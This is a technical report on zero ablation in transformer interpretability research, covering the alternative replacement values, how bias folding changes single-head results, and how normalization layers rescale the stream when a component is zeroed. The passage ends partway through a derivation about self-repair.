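# Zero ablation in transformers: why zero is not a neutral activation value

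## What zero ablation does, and four meanings of a neutral value

Zero ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network does. An experimenter runs a trained network on some input, replaces the output of one part with zeros during the run, lets everything downstream run as usual, and compares the result with that of the unmodified network. If the predictions get much worse, experimenters usually conclude that the part mattered. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares the method to a knockout experiment in genetics, where biologists remove a gene and see what changes in the organism. This report is about zero ablation in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

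Overwriting a value with zero removes the part's contribution, but it also passes a zero to later layers, which compute with it as they would with any other number. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two possible sources of damage deletion (losing information about the input) and spoofing (inserting a value that later layers process as information). A single ablation score adds the two together, so it can't show how much of the damage came from each.

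### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 model, according to the blog post *interpreting GPT*, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 coordinates. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer $l$ as

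$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the attention part of the layer and $m$ the output of its MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") part.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a query vector from the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from every position it can attend to. The scaled dot product of the query with each key gives that position a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors $v_i$. An output matrix $W_O$ maps this average to the dimension of the residual stream, so the head adds $W_O \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ to the stream.

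The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the coordinates it reads, adds a bias term (a constant that is the same for every input), and passes the total through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds its fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. Many transformers also have bias terms in their attention layers.

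The residual stream can change greatly in size as layers add to it, so the model rescales a copy of the stream before a layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, ablating one component also changes the scale at which the next layer reads the outputs of all the others.

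### What gets set to zero

To zero-ablate a neuron, the experimenter sets its activation after the nonlinear function to 0, which removes its output vector from the sum.

Zero-ablating an attention head takes more care. Most code joins the outputs of all heads in a layer into one vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. The head's slice of that vector must be set to zero before the multiplication, because afterwards each output channel mixes contributions from every head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) specifies this point of intervention. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that inserted the zeros after the multiplication. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured with this code for the model's 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important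 heads shared no heads.

Zeroing the same head's result can still give different experiments, depending on what is recomputed downstream. In what Olsson and colleagues call a full ablation, they replace the head's result with a zero vector and recompute everything downstream. In their pattern-preserving version, they first record all attention weights in an intact run, then zero the head in a second run and make later heads use the recorded weights. The ablation can then change what later heads copy, but not which positions they attend to.

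Ablating a layer's output means setting the whole of $a^l$ or $m^l$ to zero. This also removes the bias of the output matrix, if it has one. Ablating a single head leaves that bias in place because it doesn't belong to any one head.

Setting a whole token vector to zero is more drastic, since it removes the entire running total at that position and not just one term of it. In a model without bias terms, the position's key and value vectors at the next layer are then also zero. Its score against any query is 0, which softmax converts to $e^0 = 1$ before dividing by the total, so other positions still give it some of their attention but receive a zero value vector from it.

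An experimenter can also zero a direction $d$. If $d$ has length one, this replaces the stream vector $z$ with $z - (z \cdot d)\,d$, which sets the component of $z$ along $d$ to zero and leaves the rest of $z$ unchanged.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers first zeroed attention heads to find out which ones were redundant. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) turned heads off one at a time by multiplying their outputs by 0. In a translation model with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the half that processes the source sentence), only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and for 4 of those 8, translations improved without the head. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) trained a model with a learned gate on every head and removed 38 of 48 encoder heads, which lowered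 BLEU, the standard translation score, by 0.15 points. Zero is the right replacement for testing which heads a model can do without, because a removed head contributes nothing. Researchers then used the same method to study a different question, what a head does in the intact model, without much discussion of the change.

In 2020, a blog post by nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens", which converts the residual stream at a middle layer directly into next-token predictions. This amounts to zeroing every later layer. Arora's *The Hittite problem* calls it the earliest use of zero ablation, but Michel and colleagues had used zero ablation a year earlier. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time to study induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

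Zero ablation is still common. Huang describes zeroing a head and measuring the change in performance as a standard way to assign causal responsibility, and *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it throughout, with a small check against another replacement value. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed about five to ten heads at a time in models trained for step-by-step reasoning. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6. Removing heads linked to trivia questions lowered it to 0, along with the scores on the three other benchmarks. The model may need those heads for mathematics, or inserting zeros may have broken it, and the score would be the same in either case.

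Researchers who use zero ablation often know about the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in the main experiments, but acknowledges in an appendix that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state, and repeats the experiments there using averages instead of zeros. Huang lists the same problem as a limitation of the results, since an activation of exactly zero never occurred in training.

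### The other replacement values

Write $A(x)$ for the value of a component on input $x$. Zero ablation puts 0 in its place. The main alternatives are these:

- Mean ablation puts in the average of $A$ over a stated set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in $A(x')$, the component's value on another input $x'$ drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation puts in the component's value on a matched input that differs only in the content the task depends on, for instance the same sentence with other names in it.
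- Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's proposal, puts in the constant that minimizes the expected loss of the ablated model.

Li and Janson call an ablation total when the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is not, because the matched input shares most of its words with the original, and the component's value on it can still carry information about some of them. The usual measure of damage is the ablation loss gap, Δ, which is the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's loss.

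McGrath and colleagues say that zero is the simplest of these values to implement but is typically off-distribution, meaning that the network does not produce it on ordinary inputs. They make an exception for networks whose training included randomly switching off whole layers. They used resampling, which always inserts a value that the network actually produces. Because resampling is noisy, they averaged over 15 alternative prompts to get usable results.

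### Average and variation

A little algebra shows how zero differs from the mean. Any activation splits into its average over inputs and its deviation from that average on the input at hand:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta(x)] = 0.$$

Only $\delta$ depends on the input. Mean ablation removes $\delta$ but keeps $\mu$, while zero ablation removes both. Removing $\mu$ does harm only if the rest of the network has learned to depend on it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility, when discussing the logit lens, that a network might learn to use the average output of its later layers as a bias term. They therefore call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" replacement for that output.

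The ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ measures how far zero lies from normal values, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of $\delta$ (its standard deviation, or for a vector the root mean square of its length). Suppose a head writes 5 along some direction when the text is inside a quotation and 6 when it is outside, each half of the time. Then $\mu = 5.5$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and the ratio is 11. All the information about whether the text is inside a quotation is in the deviation of 0.5 above or below the mean, but zeroing the head moves the activation by 5 or 6.

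The ratio also determines how far zero moves the activation compared with the other replacements. The average squared distance between the true value and its replacement is $\sigma^2$ for the mean, $2\sigma^2$ for a random resample and $|\mu|^2 + \sigma^2$ for zero. In the quotation example, these are 0.25, 0.5 and 30.5. By this measure, zero moves the activation further than a resample does when $|\mu|$ exceeds $\sigma$.

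A large ratio proves that zero is unusual, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the ratio is 11, for example, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 1 in 121 inputs can give a value as far from the average as zero is. A small ratio doesn't show whether zero is common or rare. A component that alternates between −5 and 5 has a ratio of 0 but never outputs zero. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on 95% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a ratio of about 0.23. Zero is by far its most common value, and it never outputs its mean, 0.5. A vector can also have a modest overall ratio but a large ratio along a particular direction.

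### What "neutral" may mean

When someone calls zero a neutral value, there are at least four things they could have in mind.

People who call a value neutral may mean that it adds nothing to a sum. Wherever a component's output is added to the residual stream, only the zero vector is neutral in this sense.

Zero is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input, and this may be what people mean when they call it neutral. But the same is true of every other constant, including a vector with entries in the millions that would wreck any model. Carrying no information is therefore a weak reason to choose zero.

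They may mean that zero is a typical value, one that later layers often received in training. The examples above show that zero may or may not be typical in this sense.

"Neutral" may also describe a value that leaves later layers behaving as if they had received no information from the component. An experimenter who wants to measure lost information needs this kind of neutrality, but setting the activation to zero doesn't guarantee it. As Arora points out, the network may encode "no information" as a nonzero vector.

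The first two properties hold by construction. The other two depend on the trained weights and the data, so they have to be measured for each component, and either can hold without the other. Suppose a later neuron responds to the quotation head by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(5.5 - A)$. It gives 0 outside quotations and 0.5 inside them. With the head zeroed, it gives 5.5, eleven times its strongest normal response, and everything that depends on it receives a quotation signal much stronger than normal. (The mean gives 0, the normal response outside quotations, so the mean is not free of content here either.) If the neuron instead computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A - 5.5)$, its normal responses are 0.5 outside quotations and 0 inside them, and zeroing the head produces 0, the same as its normal response inside quotations. Zero is equally far from the head's normal outputs in both cases, but only the first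 neuron responds abnormally.

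## What the algebra shows: information, biases and the choice of origin

Replacing a component's output with any constant removes all the information it carries about the input, so zero is no better than any other constant for that purpose. The choice of constant affects only the value that later layers receive.

### The smallest possible loss gap

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done on a task without a particular component. Answering this requires what they call a total ablation, which changes only the component's value and replaces it with one that contains no information about the input. Adding random noise to $A(x)$ isn't a total ablation, because the noisy value still depends on $x$.

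A total ablation removes information only from the ablated component's output. If another head computes the same thing from the same text, later layers can still get the information from that head, and the loss may not change.

Spoofing, the damage caused by the inserted value, can happen in two ways. The value may be one that the component normally produces on some other input, in which case later layers respond as they would to that input. Or it may conflict with the outputs of the remaining components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training and that they were not trained to handle sensibly. For example, the quotation head writes 5 inside quotations and 6 outside. If 5 is inserted on every input, later layers process unquoted text as if it were quoted. If another head has detected the closing quotation mark, its output also conflicts with the inserted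 5.

The value 5 is ordinary for this head, so a replacement can spoof without being off-distribution. An off-distribution replacement does no damage if later layers respond to it just as they would have responded to the original. Li and Janson point out that nearly any intervention on one neuron produces a combination of values that never occurs in the intact network, because one can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer.

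Their main theoretical result is that optimal ablation has the smallest loss gap of all total ablations. The proof is short. Let $g(a)$ be the ablated model's expected loss when the replacement is the constant $a$, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimizes $g$. Now take any total ablation, with a replacement $R$ that may be random. Among the cases where $R$ happens to equal $a$, the inputs still have their usual distribution, because $R$ is independent of the input. The expected loss in those cases is therefore $g(a)$, and the overall expected loss is the average of $g(R)$ over the draws. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so

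$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[g(R)] - L_0 \;\ge\; g(a^*) - L_0 = \Delta_{\text{opt}},$$

where $L_0$ is the intact model's loss. The step that uses independence fails for counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the input, and counterfactual ablation can in principle have a smaller gap than the optimal constant. The result also leaves the order of zero, mean and resample ablation open.

Neither zero nor the optimal constant depends on the input, so replacing an activation with either one deletes the same information. If zero gives a higher loss, deletion can't explain the difference, and Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing, meaning the effect of the inserted value. This is partly a matter of definition, since they have only these two categories.

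Even the optimal gap may include more than the effect of deletion. Suppose a later layer outputs 1 when the quotation head's value is above 5.5 and 0 otherwise, and text is quoted half of the time. Without any information, the guess that minimizes squared error is 0.5, with an average error of 0.25. But replacing the head's value with any constant makes the layer always output 0 or always output 1, which is wrong half of the time and gives an average error of 0.5. Li and Janson acknowledge that when a component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no constant that works as a compromise between inputs. In that case, the excess over the optimal gap understates the spoofing caused by zero ablation. They also concede that the optimal constant might activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.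 That would make the optimal gap too small and the excess too large.

### How far zero moves the activation

For distance, unlike for loss, one can say exactly how zero compares with the mean. Let $c$ be any constant replacement, and split the difference between the true value and $c$ at the mean:

$$A(x) - c = (A(x) - \mu) + (\mu - c).$$

Squaring the length and averaging over inputs gives three terms. The cross term is $2(\mu - c)\cdot\mathbb{E}[A(x) - \mu]$, which is 0 because deviations from a mean average out to nothing. The average of $\|A(x) - \mu\|^2$ is the sum of the variances of the coordinates, or in matrix terms the trace of the covariance matrix. What remains is

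$$\mathbb{E}\|A(x) - c\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(A) + \|\mu - c\|^2.$$

The trace is the same for every constant. The second term is 0 when the constant is the mean and $\|\mu\|^2$ when it is zero, so choosing zero instead of the mean adds $\|\mu\|^2$ to the mean squared displacement.

The displacement formula doesn't account for what later layers do with the value, so it doesn't measure damage. The table below shows three computations that a later layer might perform on the quotation head's output $A$. The loss is the squared difference between the later layer's output with and without the ablation, averaged over inputs. Zero ablation displaces the head's output by the same amount, 30.5, in every row.

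| Later computation | Zero | Resample | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 30.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(5.5 - A)$ | 27.6 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(A - 5.5)$ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

If the later layer copies the value, the loss equals the displacement. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(A - 5.5)$, almost all of the displacement falls in a range where the neuron outputs 0, and zero ablation does exactly as well as mean ablation.

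Zero can also do better than the mean. The neuron that outputs 0 on 95% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 0.5. Inserting the mean gives a mean squared displacement of 4.75, slightly less than the 5 for zero. But if a later layer only responds to whether the value is above 0.2, its response is wrong on 5% of inputs with zero inserted and 95% with the mean inserted.

Even a very large displacement can be harmless. For example, adding 100 to every coordinate of the residual stream does not affect any later layer that reads it through LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates.

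### Moving a constant from the head to its layer

The distance between zero and a head's mean output also depends on how one divides the model into parts, and here the algebra gives its clearest result about zero. Many transformers add a value bias $b_V$ when they compute value vectors, so that $v_i = W_V x_i + b_V$, where $x_i$ is what the head reads at position $i$. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ sum to one, so the head's output is

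$$W_O \sum_i \alpha_i (W_V x_i + b_V) = W_O \sum_i \alpha_i W_V x_i + W_O b_V.$$

The last term is the same whatever the input is and wherever the head attends. (It is written $b_V W_O$ when vectors are rows.) The attention layer also has an output bias $b_O$, which all heads share because their outputs are added together, as Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. We can therefore set $b_V$ to zero for every head and add all the terms $W_O b_V$ to $b_O$, which is called folding the value biases. The folded model computes the same function as the original, but zeroing a head removes $W_O b_V$ only in the original.

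Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is 2 or 4 with equal probability, the value bias contributes 3 to it, and the layer's output bias is 0. After folding, the head outputs −1 or 1 and the layer's bias is 3, so the residual stream still receives 2 or 4. If the head is zeroed, the stream receives 0 in the original model and 3 in the folded one. With mean ablation, the stream receives 3 in both models, because the head's mean output is 3 in the original model and 0 in the folded one, where the bias adds 3.

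The same construction works for any vector $b$ and any component that adds its output to a sum. Subtracting $b$ from the component's output and adding it back as a constant immediately afterwards leaves the model's output unchanged. Zeroing the new component is then the same as setting the old one's output to $b$, which can be the mean, the optimal constant or any other constant. Mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation all give the same result before and after the change, because their replacement values shift along with the component's output.

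Both versions of the model have the same loss on every input, so the quality of the predictions gives no reason to prefer one split of the bias between $b_V$ and $b_O$ over the other, even though training left a particular number in each. Zeroing a whole attention layer avoids this particular problem because the layer's output includes $b_O$. In the example, the stream receives 0 whether or not somebody has folded the bias.

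Li and Janson's formula for an attention head includes both a value bias and an output bias specific to that head. Zeroing a head defined this way would also remove part of the layer's output bias. GPT-2 has only one output bias per layer, and any division of it among the heads is arbitrary.

Even a bias that never affects the model's predictions can change the effect of zero ablation. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) shows that the bias on the keys is redundant, while the one on the values is not. A key bias $b_K$ adds the same amount, the dot product of the query and $b_K$, to every position's score, and softmax gives the same weights when every score rises by the same amount. (This is no longer true if the model rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, as many recent models do, and adds the bias before the rotation.)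 Suppose two positions have scores of 2 and 1, which give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A key bias that adds 5 to both scores leaves these weights unchanged. But setting the first position's key to zero makes its score 0 with or without the bias. Its weight is then 0.27 without the bias and about 0.002 with it, because the bias raises the other position's score from 1 to 6.

### What the software does by default

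Whether an experimenter zeroes a folded or an unfolded head often depends on the software. TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and changing a model's activations. Its older loading function folds the value biases by default, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, and a separate function loads the model without any such processing. The developers justify folding by saying that a head's value bias "has nothing to do with the head" and is only a constant in the layer's output.

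*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced on April 17 a new loader that keeps a model's original weights by default. TransformerLens' migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. To get the old processing back, users have to switch on a compatibility mode, which folds the value biases by default. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes folding as "Same numerics, fewer parameters", which is correct for the intact model but not once a head is zeroed. A script that zeroes the heads of GPT-2 can therefore give different results after a switch to the new loader. A paper that reports zero ablations of single heads in a model with value biases should therefore state whether those biases were folded.

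GPT-Neo has no value bias, but its LayerNorm adds a learned bias to what each head reads. $W_V$ and $W_O$ map this bias to a fixed vector in the head's output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes how the library creates value biases for models without them, initially zero, to absorb the LayerNorm bias. Folding can then move these value biases into the output bias. Meta's Llama models have no attention biases and use RMSNorm, which adds no bias, so there is nothing to fold.

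A head without biases can still have a large average output. TransformerLens notes that heads often use the first position as a resting place. If each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and every text starts with the same special token, the value vector at the first position is the same on every input. A head that rests there therefore adds the same vector each time. Folding removes only the part of the mean that comes from biases, so it doesn't generally turn zero ablation into mean ablation. The two coincide in the $3 \pm 1$ example only because the bias there accounts for the whole mean.

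The old processing also subtracts the mean across coordinates from each vector that a component writes to the residual stream, which doesn't change the output of a model with LayerNorm. According to TransformerLens, centering the weights in this way gives the residual stream "a meaningful zero". That description is fair for the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but centering doesn't fix the origin in the remaining dimensions, of which the largest GPT-2 model has 1,599.

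### Zero before and after a neuron's nonlinearity

With a neuron, the experimenter also has to choose which quantity to set to zero. Let $z = w \cdot x + b$ be an MLP neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, and let $\phi(z)$ be its activation after the nonlinear function $\phi$. For ReLU, and for the smoother GELU that GPT-2 uses, $\phi(0) = 0$, so setting $z$ to zero also sets the activation to zero. For a sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1, $\phi(0) = 0.5$, so setting $z$ to zero leaves the activation at the middle of its range. The experimenter could also zero only the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ and keep the bias. A ReLU neuron with a bias of 2 would then output 2 on every input.

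Zero can be a rare value before a ReLU and a common one after it. If a neuron's $z$ is normally around −3, $z$ is hardly ever exactly 0, but the neuron's activation nearly always is. Later layers receive only the activation, so the rarity of $z = 0$ doesn't affect them.

We can also move constants out of neurons. If a neuron's activation is $3 \pm 1$, we can subtract 3 from it and add 3 times the neuron's output vector to the MLP's output bias. The model's function is unchanged, but zeroing the shifted activation is equivalent to setting the original one to 3. The usual origin is easier to justify for ReLU neurons than for attention heads, because a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for every negative $z$, so zero is the normal activation of a neuron that is usually off. Nothing in the formula for a head's output gives zero a similar role.

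Some MLPs have a further step between the nonlinearity and the output. Nanda describes models with an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each $z$ by a softmax over all the neurons in the layer and then applies LayerNorm across the neurons. This LayerNorm can shift a neuron's value away from zero. If a layer had four neurons with SoLU values of 0, 1, 1 and 2, their mean would be 1 and their standard deviation about 0.71. The neuron at 0 would become about −1.41, before any learned scale and bias. To make it 0 after normalization, the experimenter would have to set its SoLU value to the layer's average. Changing one neuron before the LayerNorm also changes the values of the others after it.

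### A head that always adds the same vector

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) reports an argument by Nanda against zero ablation that uses an extreme case. Suppose a head mainly adds a constant to the residual stream, for instance 100 on every input. Zeroing it may badly hurt the model's performance even though the head's output doesn't depend on the input at all.

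If the head's output is always exactly 100, its variance is 0 and there is no information to delete. The optimal replacement is also 100, which leaves the model unchanged, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = 0$. Any loss from zeroing the head is therefore spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. Moving the 100 into the layer's bias first would make the head's output 0, and zeroing it would then have no effect.

Zero ablation correctly shows that deleting this head while leaving the rest of the model unchanged hurts performance. But that drop is not enough to conclude that the head computes something about the text.

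Bhargav and Gu trained a transformer with three layers of eight heads each to continue sequences of vectors in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The heads in the middle layer seemed to contribute almost nothing directly to the output, so Bhargav and Gu replaced each head's output with its average over 1,000 samples. The mean squared error doubled, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that what these heads output depends little on the input. This result fits Nanda's description of a head that acts as a bias. Bhargav and Gu don't report zeroing the same heads, so the experiment doesn't test his claim about the harm that zeroing does.

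### Objections that also count against the mean

The mean improves on zero in one respect, since it doesn't depend on where one puts the biases. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) reject both in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. Their method tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by resampling the activations that the explanation treats as unimportant, and they give three reasons for not using zeros or means instead.

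Chan and colleagues object that zero and the mean both take the model off distribution in an unprincipled way, which can make it perform worse or better than it should. The mean of a set of activations may not be close to any of them. If a module's outputs are spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin, for example, zero and the mean are both at the centre, where the module's output never falls. Chan and colleagues grant that zero is slightly more reasonable for a model trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, but add that it's rarely clear how such a model handles the zeros internally. Resampling keeps each module's value realistic on its own, but it can combine a value from one text with the rest of the activations from another. Li and Janson count the damage from such conflicts as spoofing.

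They also argue that the effect on measured performance is unpredictable. They imagine a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when one module's output is replaced with its average, on data where that module is irrelevant. Say the ablation adds 1 to every prediction and the right answer is 10. If the model tends to guess 12, the ablated model guesses 13 and the module looks useful. If it tends to guess 8, the ablated model guesses 9 and the module looks harmful. Li and Janson's loss partly fixes this by comparing the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of the right answers, so the shift counts as damage in both cases. But this loss still attributes to the module a shift that the inserted value caused.

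Chan and colleagues' remaining objection is that a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. Their example is a model trained with dropout that has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, zeroing M2 is the same as replacing it with its mean. Either way the model switches to M3, and M2 appears to have done nothing. Resampling M2 makes the model perform significantly worse, because the model keeps using M2 but gets values that belong to other inputs. Chan and colleagues call the example somewhat unrealistic.

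Zeroing Nanda's constant head makes a component that carries no information look important, whereas here zeroing makes a component that the model relies on look unimportant. Li and Janson would assess this example differently, because they ask how well the model could do without M2. It could do almost as well as before, so by their standard the small gap from zeroing is right and the extra loss from resampling is spoofing. Chan and colleagues ask whether M2's output matters to what the intact model does. It does, and they would take the loss from resampling as the evidence. The disagreement is about what an ablation should measure, which no calculation can settle.

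Algebra also can't determine how much choosing zero matters in a trained model. A head's average output could be zero or make up nearly all of its output, and later layers could be unaffected by the shift or amplify it. Finding out which of these cases occur in a given model requires running it with different replacement values in the same place and comparing the losses.

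## How layer normalization responds when a component is set to zero

In almost every transformer, layers read the residual stream through a normalization step whose divisor depends on the whole vector. Zeroing a component can therefore make a later layer respond abnormally, even if none of that layer's weights read the component's output.

### One divisor for all components

Let $x$ be a stream vector with $d$ coordinates, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average of those coordinates. LayerNorm computes

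$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{S} + \beta_i, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(x_j - \bar{x})^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned factors and biases, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out $\bar{x}$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}x_j^2 + \epsilon}.$$

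*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes that RMSNorm takes less computation and that many open-weight models, such as Qwen3, use it.

If the stream is a sum of components, the normalized vector is the sum of those components, each divided by the same $S$. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this a zero-sum dynamic, in which the layer receives every component scaled down further when one grows, and receives the remaining components at a larger size when an ablation removes one.

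An example with four coordinates shows how large the effect can be. One component writes (6, −6, 0, 0) on every input. The other writes (0, 0, 1, −1) on some inputs and (0, 0, −1, 1) on the rest, so all the information is in its sign. The coordinates always average to zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result (leaving out $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$). In the intact model, $S = \sqrt{74/4} \approx 4.30$, and the next layer receives the informative part as ±0.23. Zeroing the constant part reduces $S$ to $\sqrt{2/4} \approx 0.71$, and the next layer receives the informative part as ±1.41, about six times larger. This happens even though the ablation removed no information, since the zeroed component was the same on every input. Mean ablation would leave the informative part at ±0.23, because the constant part equals its own mean.

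A neuron in the next layer might output $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_3 - 0.5)$, where $y_3$ is the normalized third coordinate. It never fires in the intact model, because 0.23 is below 0.5. After the ablation it outputs 0.91 on every input where the sign is positive. In Li and Janson's terms this is spoofing, although the neuron takes no input from either ablated coordinate. Attention can amplify the change. If a head without biases computes its queries and keys from the informative part alone, both become six times longer, and their dot products grow by a factor of 37. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring positions.

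Removing a component usually lowers $S$, but it can also raise it. Write the stream as $c + q$, where $c$ is the component and $q$ is everything else, both already centred if the model uses LayerNorm. Then

$$\|c + q\|^2 - \|q\|^2 = \|c\|^2 + 2\,c \cdot q.$$

Zeroing $c$ lowers the divisor whenever $c$ points in the same general direction as the rest of the stream or at a right angle to it. If $c$ mostly cancels something that an earlier layer wrote, zeroing it can make the stream longer. This raises the divisor, so later layers read everything else at a smaller size.

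### A whole token vector of zeros

When an experimenter sets the entire stream vector at one position to zero, LayerNorm returns its bias $\beta$ and RMSNorm returns zero. Both results require a positive $\epsilon$, since without it the formula would be 0 divided by 0. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) leaves $\epsilon$ out, defines RMSNorm only for nonzero vectors, and treats it as a projection onto a sphere.

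Before applying its learned factors, RMSNorm rescales every stream vector of ordinary size to a root mean square of 1, which places it on a sphere. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (100, −100, 0, 0) become practically the same vector, (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). An exact zero vector keeps a root mean square of 0, and the next layer never receives anything like that on ordinary text.

In a model with LayerNorm, the query, key and value at the zeroed position come only from $\beta$ and any attention biases, so they are the same for every zeroed token and generally not zero. In a model with RMSNorm and no attention biases, all three are zero. A zero query gives every position the same score, so the zeroed position gives equal weight to every position it can attend to and adds an average of their value vectors, which no trained query selected, to its own stream. The position is therefore no longer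 zero after the first attention layer, and the next RMSNorm scales it up to the usual size, however small the average is.

The zero key affects what other positions read. Without a key bias, softmax still gives it a weight of $e^0 = 1$ before normalization, and its share of the attention depends on the other scores. In this constructed example, one token has a score of 1 and three have scores of −3. The table shows the attention after an experimenter either zeroes the key of one of the three low-scoring tokens or masks that token by setting its score to minus infinity.

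| | Token with score 1 | Altered token | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Key set to zero | 71.2% | 26.2% | 1.3% |
| Score masked | 96.5% | 0% | 1.8% |

Zeroing the key raises the token's share of attention from about 1.7% to 26%. If the token's value vector is also zero, about a quarter of the head's attention goes to a vector that contributes nothing, and the contribution of the token it mainly attended to falls by a quarter. Masking does remove the token, because it sets the attention score to $-\infty$ and $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Language models use masking to stop a position from attending to later ones.

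If the remaining tokens had scores around 5, a zero key would have the opposite effect, because its score of 0 would give the token less than 1% of the attention. The effect of a score of 0 depends on the other scores, and as the key-bias example showed, even a bias that never affects the intact model can change that effect.

### Self-repair through the scale

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that the change in scale matters in trained models. They were studying self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for some of the loss from ablating an earlier part. They found that the normalization step contributes to self-repair, though they had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLPs.

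Their measurements start from a head's direct effect, which is the part of the correct next token's logit that comes from the head's output without passing through later layers. If nothing downstream responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly ΔDE, the change in direct effect. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus ΔDE.

The role of normalization is easiest to isolate in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model in which the attention heads and the MLP of each layer run in parallel on the same input. No head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads, so only the final LayerNorm can compensate when one of them is missing. Let $u$ be the direction in the stream that raises the correct token's logit, with LayerNorm's centring and learned factors already multiplied in. The intact logit is $x \cdot u / S$. If the ablation changes the head's output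 by $h$ and the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, the new logit is

$$\frac{(x + h)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}\right),$$

because ΔDE, measured at the original scale, is $h \cdot u / S$. Subtracting the intact logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

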